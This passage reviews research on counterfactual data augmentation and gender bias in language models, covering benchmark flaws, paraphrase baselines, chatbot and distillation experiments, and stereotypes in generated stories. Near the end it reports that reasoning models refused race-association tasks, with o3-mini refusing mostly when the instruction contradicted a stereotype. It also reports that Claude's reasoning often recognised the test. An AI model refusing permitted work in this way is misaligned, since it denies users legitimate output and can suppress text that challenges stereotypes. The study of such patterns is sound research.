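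One reply is to measure bias on the task directly. Several studies have done this and still found that CDA helped. Zhao and colleagues closed most of the gap in coreference, and Tokpo and Calders more than halved the gap in true positive rates on biographies. Both groups augmented the task's own data. The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a pretrained model is fair because it scores well on a benchmark, and it doesn't show that CDA is useless for a particular classifier.

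### Faulty items and the meaning of 50

The benchmarks also contain bad items, a problem that *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined. Gandhi and colleagues summarise the paper as criticising CrowS-Pairs for noise and for sentences that fail to bring out the relevant attribute, but they use the benchmark anyway because it remains popular.

A related difficulty is that word frequency can affect StereoSet scores. In one item, the model has to complete "our housekeeper is ..." with "Mexican", "American" or "computer". A model might prefer "American" just because the word is more common in its training text. The benchmark would count this as the absence of a stereotype, even though the choice would show little about whether the model associates Mexicans with domestic work.

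Liu and colleagues point out that StereoSet's race items are mostly about nationality, while those in CrowS-Pairs are about skin colour. This may be why swapping "black" and "white" improved BERT's race score by 5.6 points on CrowS-Pairs but only 0.3 on StereoSet.

A score of 50 isn't always the right target, either, because a model doesn't become fairer by losing a harmless association. Lan and colleagues note that some associations, such as the link between Christians and churches, are harmless common knowledge.

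Defenders of these benchmarks can answer that an imperfect test may still detect a real problem. Meade and colleagues take roughly this position. They write that the benchmarks have only "positive predictive power", meaning that a high score is evidence of bias but a score of 50 is not evidence that a model is unbiased. On this view, the benchmarks can more easily provide evidence that CDA failed than that it succeeded.

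### Hidden bias and bias that returns

Gonen and Goldberg found that indirect bias remained in embeddings after debiasing. INLP and SentenceDebias also edit representations, and SEAT measures associations in those same representations, so their good SEAT scores may exaggerate how much bias they removed. INLP goes further than the older embedding debiasing because it trains new classifiers until they detect little remaining gender information. But its classifiers are linear, so they can miss information that a more complex model could still use.

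This objection applies less to CDA than to most methods because CDA changes what the model learns instead of hiding the result afterwards. In the clustering test by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, the name swap removed more of the hidden associations than embedding debiasing did, though many remained. Meade and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, so their survey doesn't show which method leaves the least bias.

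Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and this applies to CDA as well. Gandhi and colleagues found that the fine-tuning text matters a great deal. They trained BERT to fill in a hidden word for a person, such as "dads", in sentences from HolisticBias. After ordinary training, the StereoSet score was 59.2 with sentences about gender, race and religion only, and 63.9 when they added sentences about body type, age and ability.

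They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning amplifies bias, but they report no score for BERT before fine-tuning. One of their treated models also has CrowS-Pairs scores of 57.25 for gender, 62.33 for race and 62.86 for religion, exactly the scores Meade and colleagues report for untreated BERT. Either the training hardly affected the model's answers or the table contains an error.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that a bias correction learned on one version of a model can work on a version that has had further training. They added the small set of weights that BiasUnlearn had learned on the base version of Llama-3 to the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model's StereoSet score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 without any new training. For Mistral, the score fell from 65.2 to 53.6. Performance on most other tasks barely changed.

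From this they infer that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased too. The experiment doesn't test that, because they added the correction after instruction training, so that training could not have undone it. A direct test would correct the base model, train it to follow instructions, and then measure its bias. This matters particularly for CDA in pretraining, since developers now train nearly every model extensively after that stage.

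### The baseline that a swap test needs

Many tests of bias change the gender in a text and count how often the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that this number means little unless it is compared with how often the answer changes for other reasons. They tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while rephrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

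A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the swap. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether patients could look after themselves at home. The share of answers that changed rose from 6% when paraphrases altered 5% of the text to 14% when they altered 60%. The researchers therefore had a model write paraphrases that matched each swap in size.

A reanalysis used these paraphrases to retest an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style when recommending treatment. Of 120 statistical tests on two Llama models, only five remained significant, all for a more colourful writing style and none for gender. Repeating the same prompt is not a sufficient control. Of 24 effects examined, 14 were larger than the model's variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than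 the effect of a paraphrase.

This baseline would change how to interpret the fairscore of Qian and colleagues, which is the percentage of predictions that change when the perturber changes the demographic group of a person in a text. Suppose that these swaps change 15% of predictions before augmentation and 10% afterwards, while paraphrases change 10% before and 5% afterwards. The gap between swaps and paraphrases is five percentage points both times, so the model has become more stable in general, but there is no sign that it has become fairer.

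Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias. Paraphrases may push answers in random directions while a change of gender always pushes them the same way, which is worse for the people affected even if both change the same number of answers. Yang and colleagues tested for this with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios. When they changed the person to a woman, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" fell by about 0.49 on average. This would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. The model's probabilities were usually much closer to 0% or 100%, so the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

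The paraphrase baseline is too high if some paraphrases change the meaning of a medical description, because the answer should then change too. With only 100 descriptions, a modest effect of gender could also go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their negative results as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing, not as proof that gender has no effect.

### Familiar questions in unfamiliar wording

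Alternatively, models may have learned to answer the benchmarks fairly without becoming fair elsewhere. Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Benchmark* with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one item, a man and a woman interview an engineer, and the model is asked who was unable to ask technical questions. The answer isn't in the text, so the model should decline to choose.

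The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each item, vary the groups and write detailed new scenarios in which the question was still unanswerable. Three other models checked the scenarios, and the researchers kept the 64% in which all three judged the question unanswerable. The researchers also reworded the questions. The table shows how often models gave a definite answer, for all eight models combined and for four of them. "Familiar categories" are gender, race, religion and nationality.

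| Model and type of question | Original items | Rewritten scenarios and questions |
|---|---|---|
| All models, familiar categories | 23.8% | 54.0% |
| All models, age, disability, appearance and social class | 29.6% | 60.8% |
| Phi-4, familiar categories | 7.2% | 63.2% |
| OLMo 2, familiar categories | 71.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3, familiar categories | 8.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, familiar categories | 5.5% | 18.2% |

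Most of the difference came from the new scenarios. Rewording only the question raised the rate for familiar categories slightly, from 23.8% to 26.6%.

The researchers interpret definite answers as bias, but their measure doesn't record whether an answer matches a stereotype. A model that chose the man and the woman equally often would score as badly as one that always chose the woman. Some scenarios may also have been answerable. When two people checked 600 of them, they disagreed with the model judges in 11 to 29% of cases, depending on the person and the category. That could explain part of the average increase, though hardly all of Phi-4's.

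Neither paper included models trained with CDA, but the problem is especially relevant to CDA because studies of it often use the same kind of edit for training and testing. Rewriting the test items would help distinguish a model that has learned to ignore gender from one that has learned the form of the test.

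## Stereotypes in generated text

Benchmarks such as StereoSet test which of several ready-made sentences a model prefers. But people mostly use language models to write, so researchers have also counted how often men and women appear in generated text and how the text describes them. Training on swapped text made these counts more even in two experiments with small models. Current models show several other patterns, and swapping could change only some of them.

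### Word swaps in a fantasy game

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, studied LIGHT, a dataset of conversations between characters in a text-based fantasy game. Crowdworkers wrote the conversations and the character descriptions. About 73% of the gendered words are male, a larger share than in any of the five other dialogue datasets the researchers examined. The descriptions mention men almost three times as often as women. One girl introduces herself by saying that she regularly cleans and cooks dinner.

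The researchers trained a chatbot on this dataset and tried three treatments, separately and together:

- Swapped copies. The researchers used a word list to add these for every dialogue that contained a gendered word.
- New dialogues. Crowdworkers rewrote existing characters for the other gender, invented new ones and held 507 more conversations. The instructions asked for diverse characters without stereotypes, but the workers still invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers left out the new men.
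- Control of gendered words. During training, a marker indicated whether the next reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. Once the model is trained, a user can set the marker to choose the kind of reply.

The paper gives results for four kinds of test reply. The first two columns below combine these results, weighted by how common each kind is, assuming that the replies are about equally long. The third column covers only cases where the human reply contained female words but no male ones. The F1 score measures how many words the model's reply shares with the human one.

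| Treatment | Gendered words | Male share of these | Male share where the human used only female words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 1.7% | 74% | 0% | – |
| None | 2.8% | 88% | 78% | 11.4 |
| Swapped copies | 1.1% | 68% | 56% | 11.6 |
| New dialogues | 3.2% | 83% | 72% | 10.4 |
| Control | 2.2% | 77% | 3% | 11.4 |
| All three | 2.7% | 75% | 7% | 12.0 |

The untreated chatbot exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. In one conversation, it wrote, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

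Only the swapped copies brought the male share below that of the human replies. The models with control seem to do far better in the third column because the researchers set the marker to match each human reply, so it specified female words only. The result shows that the models follow the marker. When the researchers set it to "both" for every reply, about half of the gendered words were male, but gendered words made up about 9% of the text, five times the human rate, and F1 fell to 9.8.

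In Dinan and colleagues' own figures, the new dialogues raised the number of gendered words and lowered F1, although the researchers write that each treatment improved on the untreated model in every respect. These dialogues added only about 6% to the dataset, which may be too little to have much effect.

The table shows that the swap reduced male words from 2.4% to 0.7% of all words, while female words stayed at about 0.33%. This is surprising, because copying the gendered dialogues makes gendered words more common in the training data. The reason may be that the chatbot searches for a highly probable reply instead of drawing one at random. Suppose that after "I serve the", the model gives "king" a probability of 40%, "village" 30% and "queen" 10%. It writes "king". If the swap evens out "king" and "queen" at 25% each, "village" becomes the most probable word, and the model writes that instead.

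Dinan and colleagues measured offensive text and human opinion only for the combination of all three treatments. An automatic classifier flagged 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the untreated model and 13.0% for the human replies. The swap is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower rate, since most insults remain insults when the gender changes. For the human evaluation, the researchers set the marker to "neither", and evaluators found it harder to guess the speaker's gender than with the untreated model but found the conversations just as engaging. This is evidence that the model can avoid gendered words without becoming dull, but the evaluation would not penalize a chatbot for never mentioning women.

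### Swapped text in distillation

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* used swapped text in two ways at once. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns both from ordinary text and from the predictions of a larger model (the teacher). For each word, the loss is

−ln P_student(next word) + KL(P_student ‖ P_teacher),

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If both the text and the teacher link nurses with women, the student learns the link from two sources.

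The researchers therefore added swapped copies to the text and also changed the teacher's probabilities. For a sentence that begins "She works as a", they combined the teacher's next-word probabilities after "She works as a" and "He works as a". One version averages them, so if "nurse" has a probability of 30% after "she" and 10% after "he", it gets 20% in both cases. Another version takes the larger probability for each word, then rescales them all to add up to 100%.

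The teacher was the small, 12-layer version of GPT-2, and the student had six layers. In a second experiment, GPT-2 was both teacher and student, so the method changed its bias but not its size. The trained models completed 10,195 sentence openings from Wikipedia about 18 groups of professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". For each group, the researchers counted the male and female texts and divided the smaller count by the larger. The table gives the average of this ratio (1 means equal counts) and the perplexity (lower is better). The altered probabilities are from the version that takes the larger value.

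| Training | Six-layer student, ratio | Six-layer student, perplexity | GPT-2, ratio | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.49 | 40.9 | 0.56 | 25.2 |
| Altered teacher probabilities | 0.57 | 41.1 | 0.49 | 27.0 |
| Swapped copies | 0.75 | 40.9 | 0.82 | 26.6 |
| Both | 0.90 | 41.7 | 0.88 | 27.6 |
| Further training on swapped text, no teacher | 0.87 | 41.6 | 0.90 | 28.6 |

Most of the improvement in balance came from the swapped copies. Altering the probabilities helped the student, but doing so without the swapped copies made GPT-2 less balanced. Ordinary further training on originals and swapped copies gave about the same balance as the full method and is much simpler. The full method's advantage for GPT-2 was slightly lower perplexity. Human raters gave the modified model's text an average quality of 2.7 out of 6, compared with 3.0 for the original model's.

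The ratio can miss stereotypes within a group of professions. If a model wrote about male and female healthcare workers equally often, but made all the surgeons men and all the nurses women, it would get a perfect score. The ratio also doesn't measure how each person is described.

The same models were no fairer at recognising occupations from biographies. The average gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.106 for the original GPT-2 and 0.107 after the full treatment. For the student model, it was 0.100 without treatment and 0.102 with it. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the gap to 0.066 in a similar six-layer model. The effects on the models' embeddings were inconsistent. In one test, training GPT-2 with swapped copies raised the association of gender with science and the arts from −0.04 to 0.75.

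In this experiment, the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on top, so fine-tuning cannot have undone the treatment. More likely, the model's representations still contained information about gender, and the classifier learned from the biographies how gender correlates with occupation. A model can write balanced text without losing that information. The results fit those of Tokpo and Calders, who did reduce the gap in true positive rates by augmenting the biographies themselves.

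### Animal stories with few female characters

More recent models are far larger and go through post-training. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models released in 2024 and 2025 to continue stories about talking animals, such as one in which a bear says "I must go to the river". The researchers used seven animals, four places and up to three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which gave 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. The researchers compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same story.

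| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

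Across all models, 9,673 stories had a male animal and 513 had a female one. More than half of the female animals were cats, and only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. Changing the temperature made little difference.

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. But this figure compares the models' average across all four places with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female, which is about a fifth fewer males and almost four fifths fewer females than people created.

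In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias, and that this has almost erased female animals. The differences between the models don't fit this explanation well. OLMo 3 used the most neutral language, yet its ratio of female to male animals was close to that of people. GPT-5.1 used the least neutral language and had the largest share of male animals. Neutral language reduces the number of gendered animals, but something else must make nearly all the remaining ones male.

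The results for OLMo 3 also differ from those of Gadhia and colleagues, who asked a model from the same family for stories about human workers. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, that model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. A model can therefore favour women in one kind of story and men in another, so a test of occupations is a poor guide to gender bias in stories about bears.

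### Stories that depend on a stated gender

A model may also write differently when the prompt gives someone's gender. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin across pairs, and analysed 62,873 stories by counting words from published lists.

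| Kind of word | Per 1,000 tokens, for daughters | Per 1,000 tokens, for sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and achieving) | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion (caring and belonging) | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |

The balance between agency and communion shifted in the stereotypical direction for all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the shift for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. In a 200-token story, a son would get about half an agency word more than a daughter. A parent would hardly notice the difference in any one story, but the pattern held for all 12 kinds of storyteller and all 35 countries.

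It is less clear that the stories themselves give boys more to do. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings of warmth correlated fairly well with the communion counts (0.67). For agency, the correlation was only 0.25, which could be due to chance. The word counts also cover every character in the story, and the main character may not have the same gender as the child.

Gadhia and colleagues found that when gender was stated, post-training increased the variety of OLMo 3's stories about men more than its stories about women. For men, variety in content rose by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations over the base model, depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the later ones. Post-training did, however, increase the number of women in stories that left gender open.

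### Longer reasoning about unstereotypical pairs

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for stereotypes in the number of tokens a reasoning model writes in its intermediate steps before it answers, which is a rough measure of effort. Their test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and usually respond more slowly when a pairing contradicts a familiar association.

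Lee and Lai ran ten tests on five models, each comparing instructions that match an association, such as men with careers, with instructions that contradict it. In one version of a gender test, the prompt tells the model always to put men's names in the category "career" and women's in "family", and then asks about "Steve". The other version reverses the instruction. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction contradicted the association. In the three gender tests, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B also used more, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer. Claude's reasoning often identified the test, and it discussed bias far more often than the other models' reasoning did.

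This result doesn't show that the models write stereotyped text. All five also needed more tokens to pair flowers with "unpleasant" and insects with "pleasant", so part of the effect may come from following any unusual instruction. The models' refusals are more directly relevant to users. Nearly all of them occurred in the tests about race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction contradicted the association, whereas 84% of Claude's came when it matched. If o3-mini behaved the same way in ordinary use, its safety training could suppress text that challenges a stereotype.

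Longer reasoning may also reduce stereotyping in a model's answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models label each word in a list with one of two groups, with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning reduced bias in some cases. The bias score adds the shares of stereotypical labels in two word categories and subtracts 1. It is 0 if the model splits each category evenly and 1 if every label matches the stereotype.

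### Which patterns a swap could change

The shortage of female animals is the pattern best suited to a one-for-one swap, because every word list includes "he" and "she". Suppose a training set has 100 stories about bears, in the same proportions as the stories people wrote in the survey: 40 with "he", 13 with "she" and 47 with neither. Adding a swapped copy of each of the 53 gendered stories gives 53 with "he", 53 with "she" and the same 47 with neither, which raises the share with "she" from 13% to 35%.

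It is uncertain whether a model trained on the swapped text would write more female bears. Dinan and colleagues' chatbot wrote fewer male words after the swap but no more female ones. A swap also can't turn a neutral story into one about a female bear, because the story has no gendered words to exchange. If post-training teaches a model to write "it", swapping pronouns in the pretraining text won't undo that.

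A swap could also help with the bedtime stories by turning each story for a son into the same story for a daughter, so that brave and capable characters occurred equally often with both. The program would have to change names and pronouns in both the request and the story. The same copies would give both genders equally varied plots, which addresses the difference that Gadhia and colleagues found. But the gender counts in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data did not explain which gender the model assumed, so balancing them might not change its behaviour much.

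Demeaning descriptions are harder to correct by swapping gendered words. The word list that Dinan and colleagues used lacks "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT, so a swap leaves them attached to women. When a word does have a male counterpart in the list, the swap adds an equally demeaning description of a man. This balances how often women and men are demeaned but doesn't make the text less offensive, so the researchers also collected new dialogues.

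Swapping gendered terms would not affect the refusals in Lee and Lai's tests of race, or the extra reasoning about flowers and insects. Swapping racial terms might weaken some of the associations behind the refusals, but in the distillation experiment the improvement was smaller for race than for gender.

These studies don't show whether developers of current models already train them on swapped or rewritten text. Walsh told UW News that most of the models are proprietary, so researchers can test them only from the outside. OLMo 3 is an exception because its training data is public.
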